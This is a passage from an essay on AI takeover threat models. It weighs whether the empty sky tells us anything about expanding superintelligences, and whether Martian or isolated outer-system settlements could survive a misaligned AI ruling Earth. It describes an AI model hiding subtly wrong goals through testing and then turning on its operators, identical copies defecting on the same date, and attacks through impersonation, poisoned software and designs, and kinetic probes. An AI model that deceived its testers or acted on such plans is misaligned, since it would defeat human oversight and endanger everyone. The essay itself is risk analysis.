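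*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", objects to this suggestion because a runaway AI that removed its makers would itself be the expanding life we fail to see. Anyone who thinks that most of the filter lies ahead should therefore think it less likely that expanding AI is the main danger, because the many civilisations caught by the filter evidently did not produce expanding AIs. Anyone confident that expanding AI is the main danger should place most of the filter in the past.

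AI can explain the empty sky as a great filter only if it perishes along with the civilisation that built it. Garrett (2024) proposes this in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, although he concedes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests how an AI might perish. Its goals might contradict each other, or change whenever it examined them. It might also stop working after learning that the world is not made of the things its goals refer to.

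Such failures are possible, but nearly every AI would have to fail after becoming capable of destroying its makers and before launching anything that lasted. Armstrong and Sandberg raise a similar difficulty for any explanation based on early extinction. A civilisation could launch its first probes within a few decades of acquiring dangerous technology, and some might settle their own solar systems before acquiring it. But if AIs did usually break down soon after killing their makers, a colony would be an excellent hedge, because it would only have to outlast the AI.

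Others argue from the empty sky that we should worry less about AI in general. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* says that either we are unique or technological progress stalls before it produces anything visible across space. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* offers nearly the same choice. But the empty sky is evidence about expansion on a very large scale, and provides little evidence about catastrophes that stay within one solar system. An AI could kill everyone on Earth and Mars without doing anything that an astronomer in another star system would notice.

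### Counting other galaxies

Hart and Tipler's calculations covered one galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their own expansion calculation backwards, counting the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now, to find out how much travel between galaxies adds to the puzzle.

| Launch date | At 0.5c | At 0.8c | At 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
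| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 17 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

The early dates are plausible. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the Milky Way that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. The count depends on their figure for dust between galaxies. If there were ten times as many large grains than they assume, they say, travel beyond our local group of galaxies would become problematic, and the argument would return to roughly its original size.

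Kipping asks how rarely self-spreading technologies must arise for them not to have filled the universe already. His model has three parameters. The spawn rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that a galaxy produces such a technology of its own. The propagation speed, *u*, is how fast the technology spreads in all directions. The start time is the earliest date at which any galaxy can produce one. Kipping calls a galaxy "infected" once the technology has made it unable to produce observers like us. He does not assume that an infected galaxy looks different from outside.

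The fraction of galaxies infected by today is

f = 1 − exp(−X_self − X_wave)

X_self is the expected number of launches within the galaxy itself, which is λ multiplied by the time since the start. X_wave is the expected number of launches elsewhere whose fronts have had time to arrive. The exponential gives the chance that neither has happened. X_wave is

X_wave = (4π/3) · n · λ · u³ · ∫ [∫ dt″/a(t″)]³ dt′

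where *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and *a* is the size of the universe at a given time, relative to today. The inner integral, which runs from the launch at t′ to the present, gives the distance a front has covered when multiplied by *u*. Cubing that distance gives the volume from which a launch at t′ could have reached us, and the outer integral adds up all the launch dates.

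The factor *a* accounts for cosmic expansion. Galaxies move apart as the front travels, so a front of constant speed passes fewer and fewer of them. When the universe was half its present size, a front that advanced one million light-years crossed a region that is two million light-years wide today. Early launches therefore contribute much more to X_wave than late ones. X_wave would grow with the fourth power of the time available in a universe that did not expand, but only with the square in one that expanded under the gravity of its matter alone, with launches from near the beginning. Tipler had already suggested that most of the universe should be full by now, but according to Kipping he never published a calculation that took expansion into account.

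Kipping uses two start times. The cautious one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. It adds Earth's age of 4.5 billion years to the age of the universe when Kepler-444, a very old star with five small planets, formed. The other is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which supposes that some rocky planets formed much earlier still. The universe is half full today if launches have been at least this common:

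| Speed | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | One launch per | Which is one per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies | 24 quadrillion stars |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies | 100 quadrillion stars |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies | 100 quintillion stars |

The last two rows differ by a factor of a thousand because the volume filled grows with the cube of the speed. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of bright galaxies in the observable universe at 170 billion, so about 170 launches at nearly the speed of light would half fill it.

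We might live in the uninfected half, but Kipping answers that the infected fraction is near half for only a narrow range of launch rates. Ten times as many launches raise it from 50% to 99.9%, and a tenfold difference is small when the spawn rate could lie almost anywhere over a huge range.

These figures are more like tipping points than strict limits. Kipping concedes that even a universe 99.9% full has gaps, and that observers could only find themselves in one of them. The model also assumes that the probes work. A commenter at Centauri Dreams objected that nobody knows whether a real machine could survive the journey and keep copying itself without the copies degrading. The spawn rate combines the chances that life begins, that it becomes intelligent, that it builds the technology, and that the technology spreads. A tiny spawn rate means that at least one of these is very unlikely, but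 we can't tell which from the model.

### Why fast expanders are hard to see coming

An expanding civilisation might still be on its way. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a constant speed, visibly change the space they take, and stop only where they meet one another.

The model tries to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If a planet has to get through *n* very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance that it has done so by time *t* rises as tⁿ. For six steps, Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilisations should then appear far in the future, around small stars that last many times longer than the Sun. The model's explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon have taken most of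 the universe, so later ones never get a chance to evolve.

They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none of them because of a selection effect. Light from a civilisation at distance *d* reaches us after d/c, and its probes, travelling at speed *v*, arrive after d/v, so we can see it coming only between those two times. Ignoring cosmic expansion, we would have 9 billion years' warning of a civilisation a billion light-years away if its probes travelled at 0.1c, 1 billion years at 0.5c, and only about 10 million years at 0.99c. If civilisations expand fast, they have already taken nearly every place from which they could be seen, and nobody like us would have evolved there to look.

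Slow expanders would be visible over much of the sky for billions of years. Hanson and colleagues find that expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with the empty sky we see. On their model, the empty sky is evidence that any expanders are fast, which is bad news for a colony.

Kipping notes that other researchers have strongly challenged the model's assumption of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues also assume that today's date is typical of when grabby civilisations begin, although humanity may never become one. But the selection effect does not depend on either assumption, because it follows from the speeds alone if expanders prevent new observers from evolving.

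### If civilisations are very rare

The simplest explanation for the empty sky is that no one else within range has built a superintelligence. If so, we would see an empty sky whether superintelligences always expand or never do, so it gives us no reason to change our minds about whether an AI from Earth would expand.

We don't know how rare civilisations are, so how much an empty sky should change our view of whether superintelligences expand depends on how rare we already thought civilisations were. Suppose someone is 80% confident that superintelligences almost always expand, gives the remaining 20% to their never expanding, and assumes that any expanders with a head start on us would be here or plainly visible. If *r* is the prior chance that nobody else came first, Bayes' rule gives their new confidence that superintelligences almost always expand as 0.8r ÷ (0.8r + 0.2).

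| Prior chance that nobody else came first | Confidence in expansion after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 4% |

The empty sky is evidence both that AIs don't expand and that we are first. In the middle row, confidence in expansion falls by 13 percentage points, while the chance that we are first rises from 50% to 83%. Only someone who was nearly sure that the universe is crowded has to abandon the view that AIs expand.

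Civilisations may be so rare that we should not have been sure of seeing any. Garrett notes that biologists' estimates for the chance of life, intelligence and technology arising on a suitable planet are many orders of magnitude below the ones astronomers often use. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) cites work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord arguing that the uncertainty is wide enough that we could plausibly be alone in the observable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg's count makes this explanation harder to accept, because civilisations must be rare across hundreds of millions of galaxies, but nobody knows the chance of life beginning precisely enough to rule that out.

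The selection effect weakens the evidence further. The table assumes that we would see signs of earlier expanders, but observers exist only where fast expanders have not arrived, and the sky usually looks empty from those places. Kipping finds that under the Self-Sampling Assumption, which is the rule that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist, we can infer little from our existence about how full the universe is.

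A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), gives more weight to hypotheses on which there are more observers like us. That counts against the hypothesis that civilisations are rare. It also counts against common, destructive expanders, because they stop observers from evolving, and it favours a universe with many civilisations that never expand. *SIA says AI is no big threat* draws the conclusion in its title. Kipping uses the same assumption to argue nearly the reverse. He reasons that SIA leads us to expect many civilisations, which we do not see, so something must be suppressing them, and spreading machines could be the cause. His argument is the weaker of the two, because he also grants that searches have covered only a small part of the possibilities, and civilisations that never expand might easily have escaped notice. Anyone who accepts SIA therefore has a reason to doubt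 that AIs expand, but there is no agreement on whether to accept it.

### If expansion is hard or unattractive

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, prefers what he calls a mundane explanation. He supposes that technology levels off not far above our own, well before anyone can harness the full output of a star, and that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations at that level, roughly 100,000. As hints of a plateau, he cites the slowing of Moore's law, studies finding that new papers and patents are less disruptive than older ones, and the fall in American energy use per person since 1979. These civilisations could build interstellar probes, but they would fear losing control of self-replicating ones, and they would get bored after meeting a few others at the same level.

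If Corbet is right about the number of civilisations, we should be far less confident in expansion. If there are 100,000 civilisations and none has produced an expander, the chance that a given civilisation produces one can hardly be more than about one in 30,000. But that result depends on there being so many civilisations, which Corbet supports with the general principle that we are probably not special. He himself says the argument is weakest in requiring either that civilisations be common enough for their encounters to halt exploration or that all of them decline to send probes.

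The two motives also apply to makers who are still in charge. Fear of losing control of a machine would not restrain one that has already escaped, and boredom would not stop a machine that wants matter and energy rather than company. According to Ivliev, the astronomer Sergey Popov has argued that rational AIs would see little point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that they would still want backups and scientific knowledge. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilisation might take distant galaxies simply to stop others from taking them first. It is much harder to believe that every AI would lack all of these motives for expanding than that any one AI would.

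A technical limit is more convincing, because physics is the same for everyone, but it would help colonies less than it seems to. A limit that stopped a small probe from reaching another star would almost certainly stop a ship full of people, so the only colonies would be in the solar system, within reach of present rockets. The limit would protect a distant colony only if it applied to something that the attackers needed and the colonists did not, such as fully automatic self-replication.

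### If the machines are hard to see

The remaining possibility is that machines have spread and we haven't noticed. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that AIs dominate space but see living things as neither a threat nor a resource, and that their scattered activity leaves no detectable trace. According to Ivliev, sending out one 10 kg probe a year at 0.01c would be enough to visit all of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years in a 10,000-year programme. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. We would probably not notice a single star surrounded by collectors in a distant galaxy.

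Ivliev argues that even quiet expanders should have left something in or near the solar system, and he takes the lack of any known artefact as evidence that none came. That inference is reasonable for large structures but much less so for a 10 kg object, which could be sitting unnoticed on any asteroid.

On this reading, the silence gives no reason to doubt that an AI from Earth would expand. It is evidence about how expanding machines behave once they arrive, since they would have had millions of years to dismantle the Earth and have left it alone. An AI with different goals might not show the same restraint. Armstrong and Sandberg also describe a version in which the first civilisation's probes wait everywhere to stop anyone else from building probes. These might well stop a superintelligence from leaving Earth, but they might also stop colonists.

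## A Mars city in regular contact with Earth

Mars is the only planet besides Earth where anyone is seriously planning a city, and nobody plans to isolate it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, would send ships about every 26 months, when the planets line up, and radio or laser links would run nearly all the time. Suppose such a city can support itself but still exchanges news, software, goods and people with Earth. If a misaligned superintelligence then took over Earth, the city's fate would depend partly on how much its distance from Earth protected it. Prominent people in the AI and space industries disagree about how much it would.

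### Musk, Hassabis and Thiel

Musk thinks the distance to Mars and the difficulty of the journey lower the risk. In July 2026 he answered a critic on his social network, X: "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars" (quoted in Basenor's *Musk on Mars*, a post on the blog of a Tesla accessories shop). A Russian news report, *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии, защита от цифрового вируса* (2026), describes his reasoning. The voyage takes about six months, which acts as a quarantine against a pandemic. A computer virus or an AI attack could travel at the speed of light, but people might still be able to stop it, because Mars is roughly 4 to 20 light-minutes away. Musk said this makes the end of consciousness much less likely, but he didn't say it removes the danger.

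The best-known reply dates from 2012, long before these posts, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Musk at SpaceX's factory. According to Maureen Dowd's 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*, Musk said that Mars would give people a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on them, and Hassabis answered that the AI would simply follow them there.

Other accounts differ. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk gave war, asteroids and the collapse of civilisation as his reasons for going to Mars, and that Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Gizmodo relays a *New York Times* version in which Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk fell silent, and soon afterwards invested in DeepMind. Hassabis doesn't explain in any of these accounts how the AI would get to Mars.

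The investor Peter Thiel revived the story in an interview with the *New York Times* in June 2025. According to UnHerd (2025), Thiel said that Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project in 2024, when he came to think that "the woke AI would follow you to Mars", along with the US government. Musk's posts a year later suggest that he hadn't given up on Mars. Thiel was also talking more about politics than extinction. But he had noticed that Earth's AI could reach Mars without an attack, because settlers might find it useful and bring it with them.

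*Elon Musk*, a 2014 profile in Popular Science, quotes Musk telling *Vanity Fair* that an AI apocalypse "may follow people from Earth". By 2017 he was saying that in some scenarios it wouldn't. Both statements can be true, because some AI disasters would probably stay on Earth. If an AI killed most people with an engineered disease, the six-month voyage would do a lot to protect the city, because travellers who caught the disease just before leaving would probably fall ill long before they landed. An AI might also kill its operators and then break down because nobody was left to repair its power stations. A superintelligence is unlikely to make that mistake, but a weaker AI might.

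### What a delay of minutes can stop

Space Daily's *Radio signals take between three and 22 minutes to cross the distance* (2026) puts the one-way delay at about 3 to 22.4 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, so a question and its answer can take almost 45 minutes.

The signal delay hampers an attacker who has to work step by step. Someone breaking into a computer usually tries something, looks at the response and then tries something else. An intrusion that takes 1,000 such exchanges would last less than two minutes between distant places on Earth, where a tenth of a second per exchange is realistic. Between Earth and Mars, it would take about four days when the planets are closest and 31 days when they are farthest apart. Defenders could notice a lot in that time, so Musk is right about this kind of attack.

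But the AI could send a program that makes the 1,000 attempts itself, from a computer inside the city. The delay would then apply only once, when the program is sent. AI agents have already broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026.

The delay also gives the colonists no extra warning. An attack transmitted from Earth and a warning about it both travel at the speed of light, so the distance delays them equally. If people on Earth need ten minutes to realise what is happening, their warning reaches Mars ten minutes after the attack, whether the planet is 4 light-minutes away or 20. To arrive in time, the warning has to leave before the attack does, which depends on how early people on Earth notice the danger and whether they still control a transmitter.

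The comparison with quarantine fails for a similar reason. Six months is long enough for most infections to show symptoms, but a program with a hidden purpose can run normally for years. Storing it for six months helps only if somebody discovers the problem in that time.

According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*, the company has put a lunar city ahead of Mars and expects to resume work toward Mars in five to seven years. Neither of Musk's protections would apply to a lunar city. A radio signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, and an investor quoted by Fortune (2026) welcomed the change in plans because the Moon is only two days away.

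### What the city would take in

Most of what a city would want from Earth doesn't require a conversation.

| What comes from Earth | Effect of the delay | How an AI could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of machines | Makes it slow and clumsy | Operate equipment directly |
| Software updates | None after arrival | Hide instructions in programs that the city trusts |
| AI models that run in the city | None after arrival | Put an agent with its own goals inside the city |
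| Designs for parts, machines and medicines | None after arrival | Get colonists to build something harmful |
| Messages to people | Slows the exchange | Persuade, bribe, threaten or impersonate |

Signal delay is a serious obstacle only to remote control, which the city could hardly use anyway. Nobody on Earth can drive a digger or repair a leaking pipe on Mars when each movement takes up to 45 minutes to confirm. Space Daily also notes that controllers have to stop sending commands when the Sun lies nearly between the two planets, usually for about two weeks. Martian crews and machines therefore have to make many decisions without input from Earth.

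The delay that makes it harder for an AI to control the city from Earth also gives the colonists a strong reason to run capable AI on the city's own computers. This is a problem for Musk's argument, because an AI running there could respond to the colonists and their defences in milliseconds.

Designs are dangerous because using them is easier than checking them. A superintelligence might send the plans for a better water purifier, and the purifier might work well for years while its control chip did something else. The city would have a strong reason to build it, because it needs clean water. Thousands of specialists might examine such a device on Earth, but a city of a few thousand people might have nobody who understood the chip.

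Persuasion takes longer over a slow link, but it can still work, as it does in letters. An AI in control of Earth could write to colonists as their parents, employers or doctors, imitating them from everything they had ever written. The delay would make the imitation harder to detect. Someone who suspects a fake voice on the telephone can ask an unexpected question and listen for hesitation, but colonists could not hold a live conversation with Earth, so the AI would have time to prepare every reply. Digital signatures could prove that a message came from a particular person's device, but they would be little use if the AI controlled the device.

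### The same software on both planets

An AI would not need to break in if colonists had already installed it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that SpaceX had merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, so the company most likely to build a Martian city also makes AI models that could help run it. Isaacson describes Musk's interest in machines that can work in factories, in offices and on Mars. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk now says that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he remains worried about AI safety. A Martian city might be very useful for spreading superintelligence but a poor refuge from AI.

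Shared software is also a weakness, because one mistake can disable both a system and its backup. This happened in 1996 on the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose main and backup navigation computers ran the same program. Less than 40 seconds after launch, a number grew too large for the program to handle. The backup shut down first, the main computer followed a fraction of a second later, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

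A city and its home planet could have the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose both use an AI model whose goals are subtly wrong, and which is capable enough to hide this during testing. With the planets 20 light-minutes apart, events might go like this:

| Time | On Earth | On Mars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The maker releases a new version of the model, and customers install it | The city receives the same version and starts testing it |
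| 1 April | The model runs power grids, factories and networks | The tests have found nothing, so the city lets the model run air, water and power |
| 1 October, 12:00 | The model turns on its operators | The model turns on its operators |
| 12:10 | Operators realise what is happening and send a warning | Colonists are already fighting their own copy |
| 12:30 | | The warning arrives |

The two copies don't have to send each other anything on 1 October, because they are the same program and could choose the same date separately. At 4 light-minutes, the warning would arrive at 12:14 instead of 12:30, so a longer delay makes things worse here. If the Sun were blocking the link, the warning might not arrive for days.

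An AI on Earth could also activate the Martian copy with a signal. If the signal left at 12:00, the copy would act at 12:20, ten minutes before the warning arrived. The distance would delay the copy by 20 minutes, but the city couldn't use that time to prepare because it wouldn't yet know about the threat.

Copies of the same AI on Earth and Mars may not behave identically, because they would do different work and learn different things. A fault might show up on one planet first. If Earth's copy turned against people a day before the Mars copy did, colonists could shut theirs down, provided their life support worked without it. The city could improve its chances by using only software that had already run on Earth for, say, two years, so that it would have warning of any fault that appeared there within that time.

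A superintelligence that knew of this rule could wait out the two-year lag, though its maker might replace it in the meantime with a newer model that has different goals. The lag therefore offers some protection, particularly against an AI that isn't very good at hiding its intentions. But the colonists would have to accept older software than everyone on Earth had, and turn down urgent fixes that might be safe.

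### Months of flight

An AI in control of Earth's factories could also send machines. Musk's six months is roughly what an efficient route takes with present rockets, and launch windows for such a route open every 26 months. Even if the AI had just missed a window, its machines would arrive after 32 months. That delay would give the colony a long time to prepare a defence, but it is short compared with the centuries for which a hedge has to work.

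A superintelligence might try to reach Mars faster than this timetable allows. A ten-tonne ship travelling at 300 km per second, a thousandth of the speed of light, would arrive in between two and 15 days. No existing engine can bring such a load to that speed, but the ship's kinetic energy would be only about what the world uses in 23 seconds, far less than a pursuit between stars would require.

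Some attacks would not need a new launch. In a city in regular contact with Earth, residents would expect ships, and some might already be on their way when the AI took control. Others would already be on the landing field, along with robots delivered by earlier ships.

Colonists with good telescopes could see most ships coming and might try to shoot them down. They would find it harder to guard the land far from their city, since Mars has about as much land as Earth. If a ship landed a 100-tonne factory on the far side of the planet, and the factory and its copies doubled their total mass every year, they would reach about 100,000 tonnes in ten years. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, but a superintelligence could bring some parts from Earth, so the factory would not need to make all of them.

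### A city that has to make its own air

Machines from Earth would have a large advantage in any fight because they don't need air. According to Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*, which draws on the science writer Adam Becker, the air pressure on Mars is so low that saliva would boil off a person's tongue as they suffocated. The average temperature is about −62 °C, and the ground receives roughly as much radiation as nearby deep space. Everyone in the city therefore depends on walls that hold pressure and machines that supply air and heat.

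If those walls fail, the people inside will die quickly. If a one-square-metre hole opened in a dome holding 100,000 cubic metres of air, the pressure would halve in about six minutes. A single 100-tonne ship could do far more damage if it didn't slow down. At 6 km per second, a typical speed for a spacecraft reaching Mars from Earth, it would hit with the energy of about 430 tonnes of TNT.

If the walls hold and only the air machinery stops, the colonists have much more time. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. With 100 cubic metres of air for each person, the gas would take about a week to reach 4%, which is immediately dangerous. In that week, colonists could repair the machinery or work it by hand, if they had designed it for that.

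A city could therefore be much less fragile than a single dome. Tunnels under several metres of rock would be hard to puncture and would keep out radiation, and airtight doors could confine a leak to one district. But survivors could not hide outdoors, however well the city was built. People on Earth who lose electricity, computers and running water can still breathe, and many can walk to a river. On Mars, an attacker would only need to destroy the city's power supply, because the residents would then run out of breathable air.

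### Musk's archive

In December 2026 Musk proposed protecting knowledge as well as people. He wants to store as much of Earth's knowledge as possible on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge* reports that he made the suggestion on *God Coded*, a podcast from the American magazine *Tablet*, and that the dangers he named included a superintelligence that kills everyone or nearly everyone.

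The archive would be text and diagrams laser-engraved on stone or another durable material, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026). It could last thousands of years without electricity. But Musk gave no list of contents, and SpaceX has no budget, launch date or mission for it. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) adds that nobody has explained how future generations would access it. The article also says his main historical example, the loss of Roman engineering after the empire fell, is somewhat simplified, because crafts and engineering continued to develop in many places.

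An archive like this could preserve science, medicine, languages, history and the designs of machines, but not the machines themselves or the skills that people learn only by working alongside someone who has them. A society that had forgotten how to build advanced technology could not fly to the Moon to read the archive, and by the time it could, it would no longer need most of the manuals. The archive would be far more useful with an inhabited city next to it, because the colonists could read it and radio what they learned back to Earth.

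An archive of human knowledge would do very little against a misaligned superintelligence. It would be useless if nobody survived, and any survivors' main problem would be the AI rather than a lack of information. A complete archive would also include instructions for building AI, so people who had escaped one misaligned system might use them to build another.

Engraved stone could still help a city under attack, because nobody can change it over a radio link. Colonists could engrave designs and simple control programs that date from before they installed any advanced AI, and use them to rebuild their air and power systems. This works only if people wrote and checked the engraved material. Musk's earlier version of the idea, which Teslarati reported, was to etch copies of Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and place them in orbit, on the Moon and on Mars. An AI model wrote most of Grokipedia,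 so it would be a poor source for checking whether an AI was deceiving the colonists.

### What the city would have to do differently

Musk says in a video quoted by Firstpost that for Mars to be a real backup, the city must be able to survive "even if the resupply ships from Earth stop coming". For protection from AI, the city would have to pass a stricter test, surviving the deletion of every program that came from Earth.

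Air, water, heat and power would need controls that colonists could understand completely and operate by hand. The colonists could practise during each two-week pause in contact by switching off the city's advanced AI and seeing whether anything essential stopped working. If the city could no longer manage two weeks without that AI, it would no longer be a hedge against the AI's failure.

The city would also need software that didn't share Earth's faults. Writing different programs for the most important systems is feasible, but the chips they run on would still come from Earth at first. To stop depending on those chips, the city would have to build its own chip industry. Older, simpler chips would be a more realistic goal than advanced ones. They are good enough to control a valve, but it would be an advantage that they couldn't run a modern AI model or train a new one that might also turn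 out misaligned.

Limiting the link's data rate would protect the city much better than distance would. Suppose an AI model takes up two trillion bytes. Over a link that carries a billion bits per second, it would arrive in under five hours. At 1,000 bits per second, it would take about 500 years. The slower link could still carry a page of text every 20 seconds, so the city could receive news, letters and scientific results. It couldn't receive films or large designs, and software updates would have to be tiny. The limit would have to be built into the receiver, because an attacker could change a setting.

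Even then, a harmful program of a million bytes would get through in a little over two hours, and persuasive letters would get through easily. Ships would be a bigger problem, since one hard drive in a settler's luggage could hold several copies of the model. The city would have to stop every ship at a distance, keep all computers and storage devices from Earth off its systems, and treat robots in the cargo as potentially hostile. It could go further and cut the link altogether, but it would then become a very different kind of settlement.

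These measures would burden the colonists every day, and the colonists would have to maintain them for decades while nothing went wrong. SpaceX would have a commercial reason to oppose them, because it could sell the same AI on both planets. Colonists would want newer medicines, better robots and video of their families. Each exception made for these would seem reasonable, but after enough of them the city would be using Earth's software again.

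If the colonists kept to these rules, Musk's claim would hold for many disasters. The city could survive an AI that people on Earth defeated within a year or two, one that broke down after destroying them, or one that could attack only through networks. The rules would not stop a superintelligence that kept control of Earth and sent its own ships. The city would then survive only if its defences could beat everything Earth's industry might send, or if the AI's goals did not lead it to attack.

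## A settlement that cuts off contact

Suppose a million people live inside a small icy body about as far from the Sun as Pluto, or 40 times as far as Earth. Their ancestors settled there before anyone built a superintelligence. They answer no messages, let no ships dock, and make all their own machines and software. A misaligned AI that took over Earth would have none of the easy routes into this settlement that it had into the Martian city. It could still try to get a message through to the settlers, or send something that doesn't need their cooperation.

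### Rendall's reply to Ord

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Rendall (2024) disputes Ord's claim that an unaligned AI that affected one world would probably affect them all. He grants that this might be true of vacuum collapse, but argues that an AI that spreads as information needs a recipient as well as a sender. Many settlements would stay in touch with their neighbours, but he finds it improbable that all of them would. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others might leave specifically to preserve humanity from this kind of disaster. Both would have reason to refuse contact.

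Rendall adds that only a minority of settlements would have to succeed. In the comments he imagines ten settlements spread around the solar system. If each independently had a 20% chance of keeping Earth's AI out, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

It is fair to assume independence if the danger is a careless radio operator or a corrupt official, because one settlement's bad luck doesn't affect the others. But the assumption is poor if the AI can attack physically, since a fleet that can destroy one settlement can probably destroy the rest. A 50% chance of an attack that killed everyone in all ten settlements would lower the 89% to about 45%, and adding more settlements could never raise it above 50%.

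Rendall admits that some messages would get through to an isolated settlement. Even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century couldn't stop people listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at tricking settlers into listening. He suggests that some settlements would use a superintelligence of their own to block communication, which would expose them to the danger they were trying to avoid. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a catastrophe, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions.

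A commenter, Kai Williams, doubted that anyone could live on another world without technology at least as good as ours. This is surely right for a habitat in the outer solar system, because the settlers would have to make their own air, like the Martian colonists.

### Attack without a recipient

Another commenter, titotal, asked why an AI that wanted to kill people would need a receiver when it could send a killer probe, which is far easier to send a long way than a human colony. Titotal added that an AI capable of wiping out humanity on Earth could probably do the same throughout the solar system, because settlements elsewhere would be more fragile and a present-day spacecraft takes only ten years to reach Pluto.

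New Horizons, the only spacecraft to have visited Pluto, took nine and a half years to get there and flew past because it had no way to stop. Present rockets would take longer to deliver a working machine. A superintelligence would probably have better rockets, and at 300 km per second the trip would take less than eight months.

Rendall replied that an AI would need "a strange set of motives" to bother with hermits. Whether it would bother depends on its goals, which are a separate question from its capabilities. He also argued that distance should favour the defenders, provided they could detect an approaching probe. A third commenter, JordanStone, objected that destructive power will always exceed defensive power. According to Rendall, most international relations scholars who find the idea of an offence-defence balance useful think it tends to favour defence. A year later, in *Interstellar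 travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), JordanStone conceded that war has typically favoured defence, but pointed out that nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to build.

Much of the defender's advantage on Earth comes from the difficulty of taking and holding territory. An AI that only wanted the settlers dead would not have to do either. It would also have far more industry behind it. At 10 kW per person, the settlement would use 10 GW, or 0.05% of the world's present power use.

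The probe is harder to spot in advance than Rendall suggests. The settlers might notice the launch, but the probe could then coast with its engine off. At 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun, an object one metre across receives about two thirds of a watt of sunlight, and if its electronics used very little power, it would give off hardly more than that in light and heat. To get a day's warning of a probe moving at 300 km per second, the settlers would have to find it 26 million kilometres away. Detecting it by radar would also be difficult, because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance.

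If the probe weighed a tonne and didn't brake, it would hit with the energy of an 11-kilotonne nuclear weapon. People deep inside the ice might survive one such impact. But a thousand such probes would carry only as much energy as the world uses in about 40 minutes.

Rendall's answer works better against machines that have to stop, because braking from that speed takes a powerful engine, and the settlers could see its exhaust. An AI would therefore find it harder to surprise them if its goal was to capture the settlement or mine the body it occupied.

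A laser attack would arrive without warning. Rendall cites Deudney's fear that giant lasers could send destructive energy across the inner solar system in about the time ballistic missiles take to cross the Earth, and asks whether such weapons could work between stars. A commenter called Arepo thought the danger was exaggerated, because lasers are hard to aim and keep focused over long distances, and one with enough range would need a huge lens that its targets could see. Arepo cited an estimate that the maximum effective range against a target that can react is about one light-second, which is less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

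A settlement inside a large body can't move out of the way of an attack. Using infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, a mirror 10 km across could focus a beam on a spot about 1.5 km wide at Pluto's distance. The AI would see the target where it was five and a half hours earlier, and the beam would take another five and a half hours to arrive. The beam would miss a small station by 40 km if the station had changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those eleven hours, but a body on a predictable orbit would still be where the AI expected it. The settlers might have years to prepare while the AI built a mirror that size, but they would have to recognise what it was.

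### Listening without replying

The settlers would have good reasons to keep a receiver running. They would want to know if an AI had taken over Earth, and they could end their isolation if people there had built a safe AI instead. Listening wouldn't reveal their position, because a receiver doesn't have to transmit. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the search for alien technology, lists staying silent while listening as one strategy for a civilisation that might face a more capable one.

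But a message can do harm even if nobody answers it. People involved in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have debated this since the early 2000s, because astronomers who picked up an alien signal would face the same problem. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab in the United States, raised it at a conference in 2002. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, he questioned a common argument that an alien signal could not infect our computers because the peculiarities of the computers' code protect them.

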